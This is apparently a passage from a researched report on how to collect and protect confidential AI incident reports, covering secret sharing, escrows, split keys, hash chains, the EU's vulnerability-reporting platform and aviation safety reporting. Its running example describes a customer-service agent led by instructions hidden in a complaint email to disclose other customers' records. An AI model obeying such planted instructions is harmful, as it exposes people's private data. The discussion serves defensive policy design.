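This would be enough to count incidents and see which kinds are becoming more common. But investigators would lose the order of events and the links between them. They could not tell from the four labels that the instructions were hidden in a complaint, or that the agent had access to every account when it needed only one. If a compromised software tool had fed the agent the instructions instead, the incident could receive the same labels but would need a different repair. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest varying the detail by use, with less in the public version than in one meant for reproducing the incident or for a court.

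Categories do not make a report anonymous, either. A form with five fields and six choices in each allows 7,776 combinations. If every combination were equally likely, about 88% of 1,000 reports would be unique. Real reports would cluster in the common combinations, but the unusual ones would still stand out. Three fields would allow only 216 combinations, with an average of nearly five reports in each, but the reports would contain even less detail.

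A form that records only categories keeps secrets out of the repository, so a thief cannot steal them there. But it offers no mathematical guarantee, and readers have to trust whoever chose the labels. A company could hide an attack by ticking "software error", and readers would have no narrative to check the label against.

### Adding up figures that nobody discloses

Secret sharing lets companies calculate a total without anyone collecting each company's figure. Suppose three firms had 4, 0 and 7 incidents with AI agents last year and want to know only the sum. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every result, so that 104 becomes 4. Each firm splits its count into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

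| | Share held by firm A | Share held by firm B | Share held by firm C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's count | 31 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| Firm B's count | 77 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Firm C's count | 22 | 45 | 40 | 7 |
| Sum that each firm announces | 30 | 12 | 69 | 11 |

Each firm adds the shares it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to 11. Firm B has seen 58 from firm A and 45 from firm C, but those numbers would have been just as likely whatever the other firms' counts were.

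The firms still have to trust each other not to collude. Firms A and C can subtract their own counts from the total of 11 and learn that firm B had none. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because the answer comes from the total. Each firm also has to trust the others to enter true figures, because nobody will notice if firm C enters 0 instead of its real count.

Financial companies have the same reason for secrecy. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposes that they use secret sharing to calculate their combined risk. According to the paper, before 2010 even AIG and Lehman Brothers had no duty to tell a regulator how much they had borrowed or how exposed they were to other firms.

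### A trial with real losses

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a related method on real cyber-attacks. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes their platform, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement. It uses threshold homomorphic encryption, according to Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum*. Each company encrypts its data and sends it to a central server. Homomorphic encryption allows the server to calculate totals without decrypting the data, so a thief who broke in would find only encrypted data. "Threshold" means that several parties must cooperate to decrypt the result, and in SCRAM all the companies must use their keys.

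The seven companies that took part had an average of 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. They entered details of their defences, their losses from attacks over two years, and which defences had failed in each attack. The data covered 50 incidents and nearly 200 recommended security measures. Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malicious software, letting attackers communicate through network ports that should have been closed, and managing logs badly.

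The pooled data showed that attacks through unauthorised network ports caused many of the most expensive losses, although all seven companies said they had blocked such ports. Pooling was worthwhile because a survey of the companies' defences alone would not have revealed this.

The trial also showed the method's limits. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype that could only count and add, and notes that people had to enter the data by hand on computers disconnected from any network. One company formatted its data wrongly. Such mistakes are harder to find when analysts cannot see the data, so such a scheme needs software that checks each entry before encrypting it.

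More fundamentally, the totals can reveal what the encryption was meant to hide. If only one company lost money through a particular failure, the total for that failure is that company's loss. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, the SCRAM team acknowledged this risk and said that a larger sample would make the size of a single incident less likely to be revealed. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty demonstrated the leak using linear programming, which can treat each published total as a constraint and work out which individual values are still possible. Magrefty found that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants, and that existing privacy methods did not work well enough on such small groups.

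One of Magrefty's two proposed remedies adapts randomised response. In its basic form, each company privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Did your agent leak customer data last year?" If the coin lands heads, the company answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the company tosses again and answers yes for heads or no for tails. A yes from any one company may be due to chance, but analysts can estimate the number of true yeses because they know how many to expect by chance. The estimate would typically be wrong by about 1% of the companies if 7,000 took part, but by more than two companies if only seven did, so small groups need a better method. Magrefty's other remedy groups similar values and publishes a summary of each group.

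The SCRAM team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, but many it approached wanted to see the first results before contributing data. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a later study of municipalities with data from 84 participants, so the method can attract larger groups. For AI incidents, it would suit the many businesses that use agents much better than the developers of frontier models, who are so few that most totals would identify one of them. In either case, it could show which safeguard failures cost the most money, but not how an attacker got past the safeguards.

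### Reports that open only when they match

Totals do not help someone who wants action on a particular case but is afraid of being the only person to complain. A matching escrow holds a report unread until someone else files one about the same person or organisation. Callisto, an American non-profit, runs one for survivors of sexual assault. Its current service, Callisto Vault, opened nationally in October 2023 to anyone with a US university email address (Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, 2026).

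*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) explains the cryptography. A user enters something that identifies the assailant, such as a phone number or a social media page's address. The user's browser and a key server together turn this into a random-looking value, without the server learning whom the user named. Reports of the same assailant always produce the same value, so the system can match them.

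Shamir secret sharing protects the key to each report by hiding it as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 20 and the line is y = 3x + 20. One user's report contains the point (2, 26). On its own this reveals nothing, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. A second report about the same assailant contains another point on the line, (5, 35). Only one line passes through both points, and it crosses the axis at 20. Real systems use far larger numbers and, as in the example with the three firms, arithmetic that wraps round.

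After a match, a lawyer outside Callisto can decrypt the reports and contact each user separately. Legal privilege protects the reports the lawyer reads. Callisto's staff never have a key that would reveal who is involved, so a court order served on Callisto would produce only encrypted data. Rajan and colleagues designed the system so that someone who broke into only one of its two servers would learn nothing about the reports. Users still have to trust that nobody controls both servers and that the lawyer is honest.

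*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes two attacks on this design. The key server learns who is filing a report, but not whom the report is about. In the first attack, an assailant who controls the server sees their victim's name soon after an assault and could guess that the report is about them. In the second, an attacker asks the key server for the value that corresponds to a particular person, then breaks into the database and counts the reports with that value.

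An assailant can also exploit any matching escrow without breaking in, by filing a false report against themselves and waiting for it to match. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media identifiers into Callisto. The lawyer therefore checks that each report is genuine before doing anything else, and Callisto does not automatically put users in direct contact. People have also uploaded terabytes of data to raise Callisto's running costs, so it no longer accepts attachments. These are some of the few documented attacks on a working confidential reporting system by people who wanted to expose its users or damage it.

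Arun and colleagues propose dividing the escrow among several independent organisations, so that an attacker would have to control at least half of them. Each report would be tied to a verified identity, which the organisations could recover together only after a match. An assailant who filed a false report would then be exposed along with the victims. Users could also choose how many matching reports they wanted before theirs opened. If three people chose 2, 3 and 5, all the reports would stay closed. If a fourth person then chose 3, every report except the one with a threshold of 5 would open. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes another escrow, WhoToo, which also keeps the identity of the accused confidential and makes false accusations traceable.

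An AI company's employees could use an escrow to report that their employer was hiding incidents. Their reports would be easy to match by the employer's name, and several employees might be willing to speak together even if none would speak alone. The employer could probe the escrow by asking a loyal employee to file a false report, so the escrow would need the same checks as Callisto.

An escrow would work much less well for technical flaws. Two companies may describe the same flaw in different words, so their reports would never match. Even with good matching, the first company's report of an unpatched vulnerability would stay locked while attackers moved on to the next company. Many reports would stay locked permanently. According to a Stanford Law School profile of Callisto, 15% of victims who used its early campus system matched with another victim. A scheme for AI incidents would therefore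 need a separate, immediate route for urgent reports.

### Keys split among several holders

A repository can also use secret sharing to protect reports from theft without waiting for a match. It encrypts each report and divides the key among several organisations, such as a regulator, a university and a standards body. Recovering the key takes two shares if it is divided using a straight line, three if it is divided using a parabola, and more for more complicated curves.

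The number of shares required affects the risk of both theft and loss. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of having its share stolen and a separate 2% chance of losing it. These figures are invented and assume that the risks are independent between holders.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that nobody can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 2% | 2% |
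| Five holders, any three needed | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Seven holders, all needed | Almost zero | 13% |

SCRAM requires every holder to take part, which makes sense for a calculation that takes a few days and that the companies can repeat. The same rule would be a poor choice for reports that investigators may need years later, because one careless or uncooperative holder could make them unreadable. Requiring any three of five holders is much safer, provided that the holders are independent and do not, for example, all store their shares with the same supplier.

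A split key protects a report only until the keyholders open it, so it would not have stopped the HackerOne employee, whose job was to read reports. It would also be impractical for reports that staff read every day. It is better suited to full traces and other originals that investigators seldom need. For example, after Toronto Crime Stoppers passed a redacted tip to the police, the original could have been locked this way on P3's servers. A thief with one customer's account might then have found only the redacted version.

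Weitzner's slides also recall an older debate about whether companies should keep spare keys so that police can read encrypted messages. In 2015, Weitzner and other experts argued that such systems keep keys for too long, make software more complicated and create central points to attack. Splitting the key helps with the last problem but not the other two.

### Logs that show later changes

Hash chains are a common way to reveal tampering with logs and reports. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

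| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of this entry and the previous fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads complaint | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent queries billing database | a903 |
| 3 | Agent sends reply | 51fd |

If an employee of the broadband company later removes the database query, the last fingerprint will no longer be 51fd. An investigator who wrote down 51fd on the day of the incident can tell that somebody has changed the log.

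Without an outside copy of the last fingerprint, the employee could remove the query, recalculate every later fingerprint and present a new chain with no visible fault. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to another organisation. Investigators have to trust that organisation to keep the fingerprint safe, but it does not need to see the log. The employee can still change anything recorded since the last fingerprint was sent, so hourly copies protect the log better than weekly ones.

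A hash chain also cannot show that any entry is true. If an attacker already controls the agent and makes it record "Agent reads manual" instead of "Agent reads complaint", the chain will preserve the false entry. This risk is smaller if a separate program records what the agent does, because the attacker would then have to take over that program too. A company could also add a false report to a valid chain.

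Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a repository that needs to delete old reports can chain a fingerprint of each report and store the report elsewhere. Before calculating the fingerprint, it should add a long random number to the report. Otherwise a thief who had only the fingerprints could test guesses such as "Agent queries billing database" until one matched. When the report is no longer needed, the repository can delete both it and the random number. The chain still works, and the remaining fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the report's contents.

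## How working systems limit access, content and retention

Existing reporting systems rely less on cryptography than on rules about who may open a report, how much information the form can hold, and when staff must destroy identifying details. The EU has published detailed rules of this kind for a platform that receives reports of software flaws. American aviation has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. The bodies that receive AI incident reports have mostly published only the secrecy clauses in their founding laws.

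### The EU's platform for exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious person has used. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into an update. Both kinds of report go through the Single Reporting Platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the platform was live three days after the duty began. The platform won't accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until a later version, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

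The Act covers AI products if they are software sold in the EU, such as an assistant that people install on their computers. A service that runs entirely in the cloud usually falls outside it, unless a product depends on that service to work. In the example of the broadband company whose customer-service agent leaked other customers' records, any duty would fall on the maker of the agent software. If the maker has reliable evidence that someone used a prompt injection against a customer, the flaw probably counts as actively exploited. The platform may therefore receive reports of attacks on AI agents before there is a system designed for such reports. The European Commission told an expert group in 2026 that it had made progress on how the Act relates to the AI Act.

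### From early warning to final report

A manufacturer reports an exploited vulnerability in three stages.

| Stage | Deadline | What the form requires |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation | Product, affected versions, short summary, countries where it is sold if known |
| 72-hour notification | 72 hours after the same moment | How the flaw and the attack work in general terms, measures taken, what users can do |
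| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Full description, severity, impact, the measure itself, any information about the attacker |

The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires very little in the early warning, which is the first stage of reporting. The warning has to list the countries where the product is sold, if the manufacturer knows them. The form requires more. According to ENISA's glossary for the form, manufacturers must give the product's name, its exact versions and a summary of up to 4,000 characters within 24 hours. In the glossary's model summary, an attacker is exploiting a flaw in version 4.2 of a product, and a workaround exists. A thief who read this would know which product to examine, but not what to look for.

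The 72-hour notification is more dangerous. The glossary's example for this stage describes a flaw in a product's management interface that lets a remote user skip the login and carry out privileged actions. The AI agents in the CyberGym tests received a description of about this length and the source code, and the best of them triggered most of the flaws. Manufacturers often have to send such a description before they have a fix.

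The manufacturer normally submits the full description once users can protect themselves. However, either a fix or a workaround starts the 14-day period, so the manufacturer may have to describe a flaw that is still in the product. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, even if the manufacturer has not repaired anything.

These exceptions would matter more for AI agents. The maker of an agent can often add a filter that blocks one wording of an attack without removing the underlying weakness. If the filter counts as a protective measure, the maker must explain an attack that may still work when reworded. If the maker finds no measure at all, the 14-day period never begins, and the authorities may never get the full account.

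The form also limits how much a thief could take. None of the 38 fields in the glossary accepts an attached file, and the longest ones hold 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words. A company could not easily submit an agent's full trace or months of customers' emails, even by mistake. But the form has no separate fields for the text that manipulated a model, the tools the model called or what it had stored in memory, so an AI reporting system could copy the stages and the length limits but would need different fields.

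### Who receives a report, and who has to wait

Each manufacturer reports to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), in the country where it makes most of its security decisions. ENISA receives the report at the same time. CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold get the report when the first CSIRT passes it on. A manufacturer that picks the wrong CSIRT shows the report to a body that does not need it, and may have to file again.

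CSIRTs probably share reports manually on the CRA Single Reporting Platform. According to ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance*, dated August 2026, the other CSIRTs receive each stage of a report only after the CSIRT that received it distributes it by hand. ENISA's separate instructions on exceptional cases also describe manual sharing, but its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* describes the platform as sending reports automatically. Manual sharing gives a person the chance to stop a dangerous report from spreading, although the Act requires that person to pass it on "without delay".

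If a product is sold in all 27 member states, 27 CSIRTs and ENISA may hold the report. Suppose the receiving CSIRT passes on the details on the third day and the manufacturer publishes a fix on the thirteenth. The other 26 CSIRTs then hold a description of an unpatched vulnerability for ten days. If the receiving CSIRT waits for the fix, only that CSIRT and ENISA hold it during that time. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, also receive the parts of the report they need for their work.

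The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), adopted in December 2025, sets out when a receiving CSIRT may delay. Neither the Council nor the European Parliament objected to it, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 20 April 2026. The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, and restrictions on how recipients handle the report must not be enough to contain those risks. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

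- the manufacturer expects to offer effective protection within 72 hours;
- the report contains enough information to build an attack, particularly one that people with little skill could use;
- the other CSIRTs can protect their countries with only part of the report;
- the receiving CSIRT is acting as a trusted go-between for a researcher and a manufacturer who are still dealing with the flaw in confidence.

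Under the first condition, the CSIRT must share the report if the promised protection does not arrive in time. The condition about easily built attacks allows the CSIRT to hold the report until effective protection exists. This condition fits prompt injection well, because the attack can be a few plain sentences, but if nobody knows how to fix the weakness, other countries could go without a warning for months. Sharing part of the report would usually be better, since a CSIRT can recommend restricting an agent's access to customer records without revealing how the attacker worded the email.

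A receiving CSIRT can also withhold reports from a particular CSIRT if that CSIRT has suffered a break-in or there is good reason to think it cannot keep them confidential. The regulation gives outdated software and a serious lack of resources as examples of such reasons. The rule is sensible for any network of repositories, but a national agency may hesitate to declare another country's CSIRT untrustworthy.

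If someone breaks into the platform, ENISA must inform the CSIRTs and the Commission. Under the regulation's introduction, the receiving CSIRT should stop passing on reports through the platform until it is secure, but the binding article only permits this. The regulation does not restrict ENISA's own access or direct manufacturers to stop filing. Its reporting articles also do not require ENISA to warn manufacturers whose reports an intruder may have read. Those manufacturers would need to know quickly so they could fix every flaw the intruder had seen, which is how Mozilla limited the damage from its own breach. An AI incident scheme should promise to notify those who filed reports, as well as other authorities, of a breach.

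### When ENISA sees only part of a report

A manufacturer can ask for some details to be kept from ENISA for a time. The Act calls the grounds for this "particularly exceptional circumstances". The manufacturer must indicate at least one of them:

- as far as is known, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the receiving CSIRT's country;
- sharing the information further would probably harm that country's essential interests;
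- sharing it would create an imminent high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns that the manufacturer has filed a report and raised security grounds, which product the report concerns, and the general nature of the attack. It gets the rest when the receiving CSIRT releases it. ENISA can recommend release if it sees a risk to the whole EU market, but the receiving CSIRT decides.

The partial view protects less than it seems to, because ENISA's instructions limit it to 72-hour notifications of exploited vulnerabilities. By then, ENISA has already received the early warning, which includes the product's versions and the summary. A careful manufacturer would therefore keep technical details out of the summary. The partial view does not cover severe incidents, although a report on one may describe exactly how attackers got into the manufacturer's own systems.

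The form also has a field where the manufacturer explains how sensitive the information is. This field is optional in the early warning and becomes compulsory only at 72 hours, if the information is available. A CSIRT that acts quickly could therefore pass on an early warning before it learns that the manufacturer considers it sensitive. An AI scheme could avoid this by making sensitivity the first question on its form.

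### Accounts, impostors and outages

Anyone who files on the platform needs a personal EU Login account with multi-factor authentication, which Mozilla also introduced after its breach. The platform takes the person's name and email address from that account, and ENISA's *CRA SRP Guidance* says the person cannot edit them on the platform.

These rules do not prove that the person works for the manufacturer. The receiving CSIRT checks this separately, and how and how quickly it does so may vary by country. Until that check is complete, the representative can file up to 20 notifications. The limit was originally ten, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

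Some allowance like this is necessary because an honest company might miss the 24-hour deadline while waiting for approval. But an impostor could use it to send 20 false reports in a manufacturer's name, and ten impostors could send 200. ENISA can block accounts that break its terms, and CSIRTs can close invalid reports. Staff could also phone the manufacturer at a publicly listed number before acting on a report from an unverified sender.

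Each manufacturer can have one primary representative and up to 20 secondary ones. All of them can read and update every report filed for the company, except colleagues' unfinished drafts. This lets a colleague complete a report when the person who began it is away, but an intruder who takes over any one of these accounts, of which there can be up to 21, could also read everything the company has filed. An AI developer with many open cases would be safer if each representative could see only the cases assigned to them.

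The platform has some protection against tampering. When someone submits a report, every representative of the company gets an email, so a real employee may notice a report that an impostor filed from a stolen account. Nobody can edit a notification after its final report has been submitted. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, an upgrade on 20 October 2026 changed how primary representatives invite secondary ones, but the older method still worked for a short period.

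When the platform is down, manufacturers are supposed to wait and file once it is back up. If a flaw is urgent, ENISA allows them to contact their CSIRT directly, but they must still file on the platform later. Ireland has set up an email address for such cases. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page states that the CSIRT will accept emails only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. The page gives no encryption key for the address.

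An attacker who could disable the platform might therefore delay official reports and lead some manufacturers to describe unpatched vulnerabilities in ordinary emails. ENISA already publishes an encryption key for people reporting security problems with the platform. AI schemes could publish a key for incident reports and test the fallback before they need it.

The Act's reporting articles set no date for deleting notifications. A deletion date would matter most for reports about AI agents, because their weaknesses often have no reliable fix.

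### The case against early reporting

The Commission's first draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act*, would have given ENISA more information sooner. Manufacturers would have sent ENISA details of any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, and ENISA would have forwarded them to the CSIRTs concerned.

In October 2023, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter to the lawmakers negotiating the Act. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a constantly updated collection of unpatched vulnerabilities, but could not use it to protect people while no fix existed. Agencies might exploit the flaws for spying, and criminals or hostile states might steal the collection. Hurried reporting could also disrupt researchers' and manufacturers' work on a fix, and make manufacturers less willing to hear about flaws.

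The experts asked lawmakers to remove the duty or change it. The changes would ban the use of reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. Manufacturers would report only within the 72 hours after protection became publicly available, and they would not have to report flaws that researchers exploited in good faith.

The EU lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline. In the law's introductory recitals, they argue that CSIRTs need an overview of exploited flaws to help protect important organisations, such as hospitals and energy suppliers. They also argue that most products are sold throughout the EU, so a flaw exploited in one country threatens the others. The Commission adds in its delegated regulation that CSIRTs with access to the information can take protective measures.

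The final Act meets some of the objections:

- Good-faith research does not trigger the duty, because only exploitation by a malicious person counts.
- The 24-hour stage no longer requires details of the flaw by law, and the full description follows a fix or workaround.
- CSIRTs may delay sharing, and where no protection exists, they must share information about the flaw only with those who need to know.
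- Filing a report does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

The experts' two most important demands were a ban on using the reports for spying and permission for manufacturers to wait for a fix before telling anyone. The reporting articles include neither. The lawmakers thus reduced the amount of early information without accepting the main argument against collecting it.

Whether the experts were right depends on what a CSIRT can do before a fix exists. If the only protection is a patch that nobody has written, sharing information about the flaw adds risk and protects few people. If users can disconnect a feature or watch for signs of an attack, an early warning is useful. The attackers exploiting a flaw already know about it, so secrecy protects users only from other attackers. Early warnings are often useful for AI agents, because the organisation using an agent can restrict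 its access without waiting for the maker. A warning about an agent is therefore easier to defend if it describes the restriction and leaves out the attack.

Little evidence exists yet about how the compromise works in practice. Every two years, ENISA must report on trends to the Cooperation Group, where member states and the Commission coordinate cybersecurity policy. The first report is due by September 2028.

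### How aviation separates names from accounts

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

The top part of the form, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details. The rest holds the account of what happened. NASA processes a report in roughly this order:

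1. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and look for urgent hazards.
2. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.
3. Staff stamp the identification strip with the date and return it to the reporter as proof of filing.
4. Analysts remove the names of people and organisations from the account, and generalise or delete dates, times and other details that could reveal who was involved.
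5. The de-identified account goes into a public database, and staff destroy the original.

An entry in the database typically gives the month instead of the day and a six-hour period instead of the exact time. The code ZZZ often replaces the name of an airport. NASA can warn an airport or manufacturer about a hazard without naming the person who noticed it.

The promise does not cover reports of crimes, which NASA sends to the Justice Department, or reports of accidents, which it sends to the accident investigators. Both are passed on with the reporter's identity. FAA rules forbid the FAA to use other reports as evidence against the reporter. A pilot can also use the returned strip to avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, if the pilot filed within ten days and meets some other conditions.

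Returning the strip protects the reporter from a later break-in because NASA no longer has the name. In a scheme that receives 100 reports a week, an intruder would find about 300 names if the scheme kept them for three weeks, and about 52,000 if it kept them for ten years. P3, the tip platform whose oldest stolen records were 38 years old, was much closer to the second case.

The method is harder to use for AI incidents for three reasons. First, an attack planted in an agent's memory may come to light months later, when the strip has gone and an investigator can no longer call the reporter back. Second, a two-part form separates only the reporter's details, but a trace may have hundreds of customers' names scattered through it. Third, many crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a few companies may use an unusual AI agent, so removing the date and the company's name may not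 hide which of them filed the report.

The scheme could address the first problem by giving each reporter a random case code and deleting their contact details, so that only the reporter keeps the link to the report. Investigators could then leave questions under that code, and the reporter could read and answer them without giving a name. The scheme should store only a cryptographic hash of each code, so that a break-in like the one at P3 would not expose the codes.

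EU Regulation 376/2014 covers both mandatory and voluntary reports of aviation incidents. It forbids national authorities to record personal details in their incident databases. Its definition of de-identification covers personal names and also the name of an organisation if that could reveal a person. Authorities and companies may use the reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame. Employers may not punish staff for reporting, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Outsiders who want data must apply to a contact point, which judges each request separately.

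The European system does less than NASA's to keep people's personal details from their own employers, because many reports go to the employer first. The regulation therefore requires employers to designate staff to handle reports independently, and to keep personal details from anyone else unless absolutely necessary. AI companies that collect reports internally before reporting to an authority would need the same separation.

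### Secrecy rules for AI incident reports

Article 78 of the AI Act has the most complete set of rules on confidentiality for AI incidents. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. They may request only strictly necessary data, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The article also covers reports that makers of the most capable general-purpose models send to the Commission's AI Office.

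These principles are sound, but an authority has to turn them into a timetable. One market surveillance authority could argue that it needs a trace for as long as the company might appeal against a fine, while another could reach a different answer about the same incident. A rule such as "delete the trace one year after the case closes, unless a named official extends the period" would be easier to check.

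Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models report incidents to the AI Office in stages. After its first report, a company sends updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can redact information where other EU law requires this. The company also keeps its own records of the incident for at least five years, so thieves could look for the evidence there even if the AI Office deletes its copy quickly.

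California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law, so a competitor cannot obtain one through a records request. But the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. This requirement is weaker than the need-to-know rule that the law applies to reports on models that developers use internally. The legislature could extend that rule to all incident reports.

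New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. The state's general freedom-of-information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would endanger computer security. MITRE, which runs a voluntary AI incident scheme, is a private non-profit, so public-records laws do not apply to it directly. They might apply to copies of incident reports that it gave to a federal agency.

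| Regime | Where reports go | Requests from the public | Who else may receive them | Deletion by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority | National rules differ | The Commission, fundamental-rights bodies in some cases, foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | When no longer needed |
| AI Act, most capable models | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | EU access law, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations | As above, under Article 78 | When no longer needed |
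| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | No period in the Act |
| MITRE's scheme | Online form | Not directly covered | Participants, in anonymised form | No period in a public law |

The main weakness of AI incident reporting compared with aviation is that the recipients of reports are often enforcers. NASA cannot fine a pilot, but a market surveillance authority can use an incident report to begin investigating the company that filed it. Secrecy clauses protect the company from competitors and journalists but do not address its fear of the recipient. MITRE is closest to NASA in this respect, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use the reports for enforcement.

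None of the AI regimes appears to have published a security design that explains how the recipient encrypts reports, who holds the keys, how it records access and what it would do after a break-in. Some details should stay secret, but ENISA has published its login rules, user roles and form fields without revealing much that would help an attacker. Its FAQ also doesn't describe how the platform encrypts reports, and mentions only security measures and tests before and after launch. Companies asked to send traces to an AI authority would have good reason to request more detail than ENISA gives.

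### Three versions of one report

The broadband company's detailed report had 11 fields, and almost nobody needs all of them at once. A scheme could instead ask for an early warning on the first day, build a restricted file during the investigation and publish a short entry afterwards.

| Field | Early warning | Restricted investigation file | Public entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack message | Dropped | Full text | Type of attack only |
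| Product and model version | Kept | Kept | Product only, once protection exists |
| Reasoning trace | Dropped | Steps from the complaint to the reply | Dropped |
| Conversation history | Dropped | Only messages the agent used | Dropped |
| Agent memory | Dropped | Entries the agent read or changed | Dropped |
| Tool calls | Dropped | Exact queries, with counts instead of customer records | Dropped |
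| System prompt | Dropped | Only sentences that affected the result | Dropped |
| Messages between agents | Dropped | Only if they spread the attack | Dropped |
| Access token | Dropped | Fingerprint of the cancelled token | Dropped |
| Permissions | Given as a restriction others can copy | Full list | "Wider access than the task required" |
| Response timeline | Date of discovery | Full | Half-year of the incident |

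The early warning has to help other companies that day. It could state that the agent, in a named version, disclosed records it should have kept private, that no fix exists, and that companies should limit the agent to the account of the customer it is answering. It should not mention the hidden passage in the complaint, because even one sentence about it could be enough for someone to start trying variations. The company can describe the attack directly to the maker, who needs the details to work on a fix.

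A clever reader might still guess from the restriction that the agent can reach other customers' accounts. But a company that follows the advice is protected against any email that targets those accounts, however it is worded, whereas a copy of the original email would help it block only similar ones.

Investigators need the full attack message, since a small change in wording can affect whether the attack works. The scheme should store the message separately from any text that a language model reads, or the scheme's own triage model might follow the instructions in it. The reasoning trace can start with the complaint and end with the reply, because earlier steps concern other customers.

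Old emails and notes in the agent's memory belong in the file only if the agent used them, but the investigator should be able to ask the company for more in case the attacker planted something weeks before. The exact database queries show what the agent tried to do, and the investigator can usually understand them without the customers' names and debts. A summary such as "The query returned 14 accounts with addresses and balances" is enough to judge the harm.

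The system prompt may contain a badly worded instruction that let the attack succeed. The file should include that instruction and enough surrounding text to make sense of it. An investigator who doubts the selection can read the rest of the prompt at the company. The file can leave out messages to the agent that decides on refunds if they did not carry the attack further, provided it records that someone checked.

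An incident report doesn't need to contain a working access token. The company should cancel the token before filing, and investigators can use its fingerprint to find it in other logs. Investigators need the full list of permissions and the full timeline, because excessive access and nine days without detection were both causes of the damage. A thief could also use those two fields to find the company's weaknesses, which is a reason to encrypt the file with a key split among several holders and record every time someone opens it.

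Naming the product in the public entry makes the company easier to identify. In the earlier calculation, about ten of 2,000 companies matched an entry that gave a broad sector, a half-year and the disclosure of customer data. If the entry also names the agent software, and that software has a tenth of the market, the expected number of matches falls to about one (9.75 × 0.1). Dropping the sector brings it back to about ten (2,000 × (650/2,000) × (300/2,000) × 0.1). The entry should name the product and omit the sector, because the product name is more useful to other users.

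The entry still omits the main lesson of the incident, that a customer's email can make the agent hand over other people's records. Adding this would again point to one company. The maker could instead publish it in a security notice about the product that doesn't mention any incident. Software makers routinely describe flaws without naming the customers affected. The scheme should avoid publishing its entry in the same week as the notice, because readers could connect the two.

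Each version also needs its own deletion date. The scheme can replace the early warning as soon as the maker's notice appears. Once investigators have confirmed the cause and any legal deadline has passed, it can delete most of the restricted file and keep the confirmed cause for research. The public entry can stay online. The scheme cannot recall copies readers have already made, but it should check the entry again after a court case or news story reveals new details.

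## Studies of how confidentiality affects reporting and learning

Other companies cannot learn from details that a scheme leaves out of its public entries. The usual argument for withholding them is that people report more when they trust the recipient to keep their reports secret. No published study appears to have tested this directly by offering similar organisations different degrees of secrecy and counting their reports. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns ordinary cyberattacks or aviation.

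### Surveys of organisations that kept quiet

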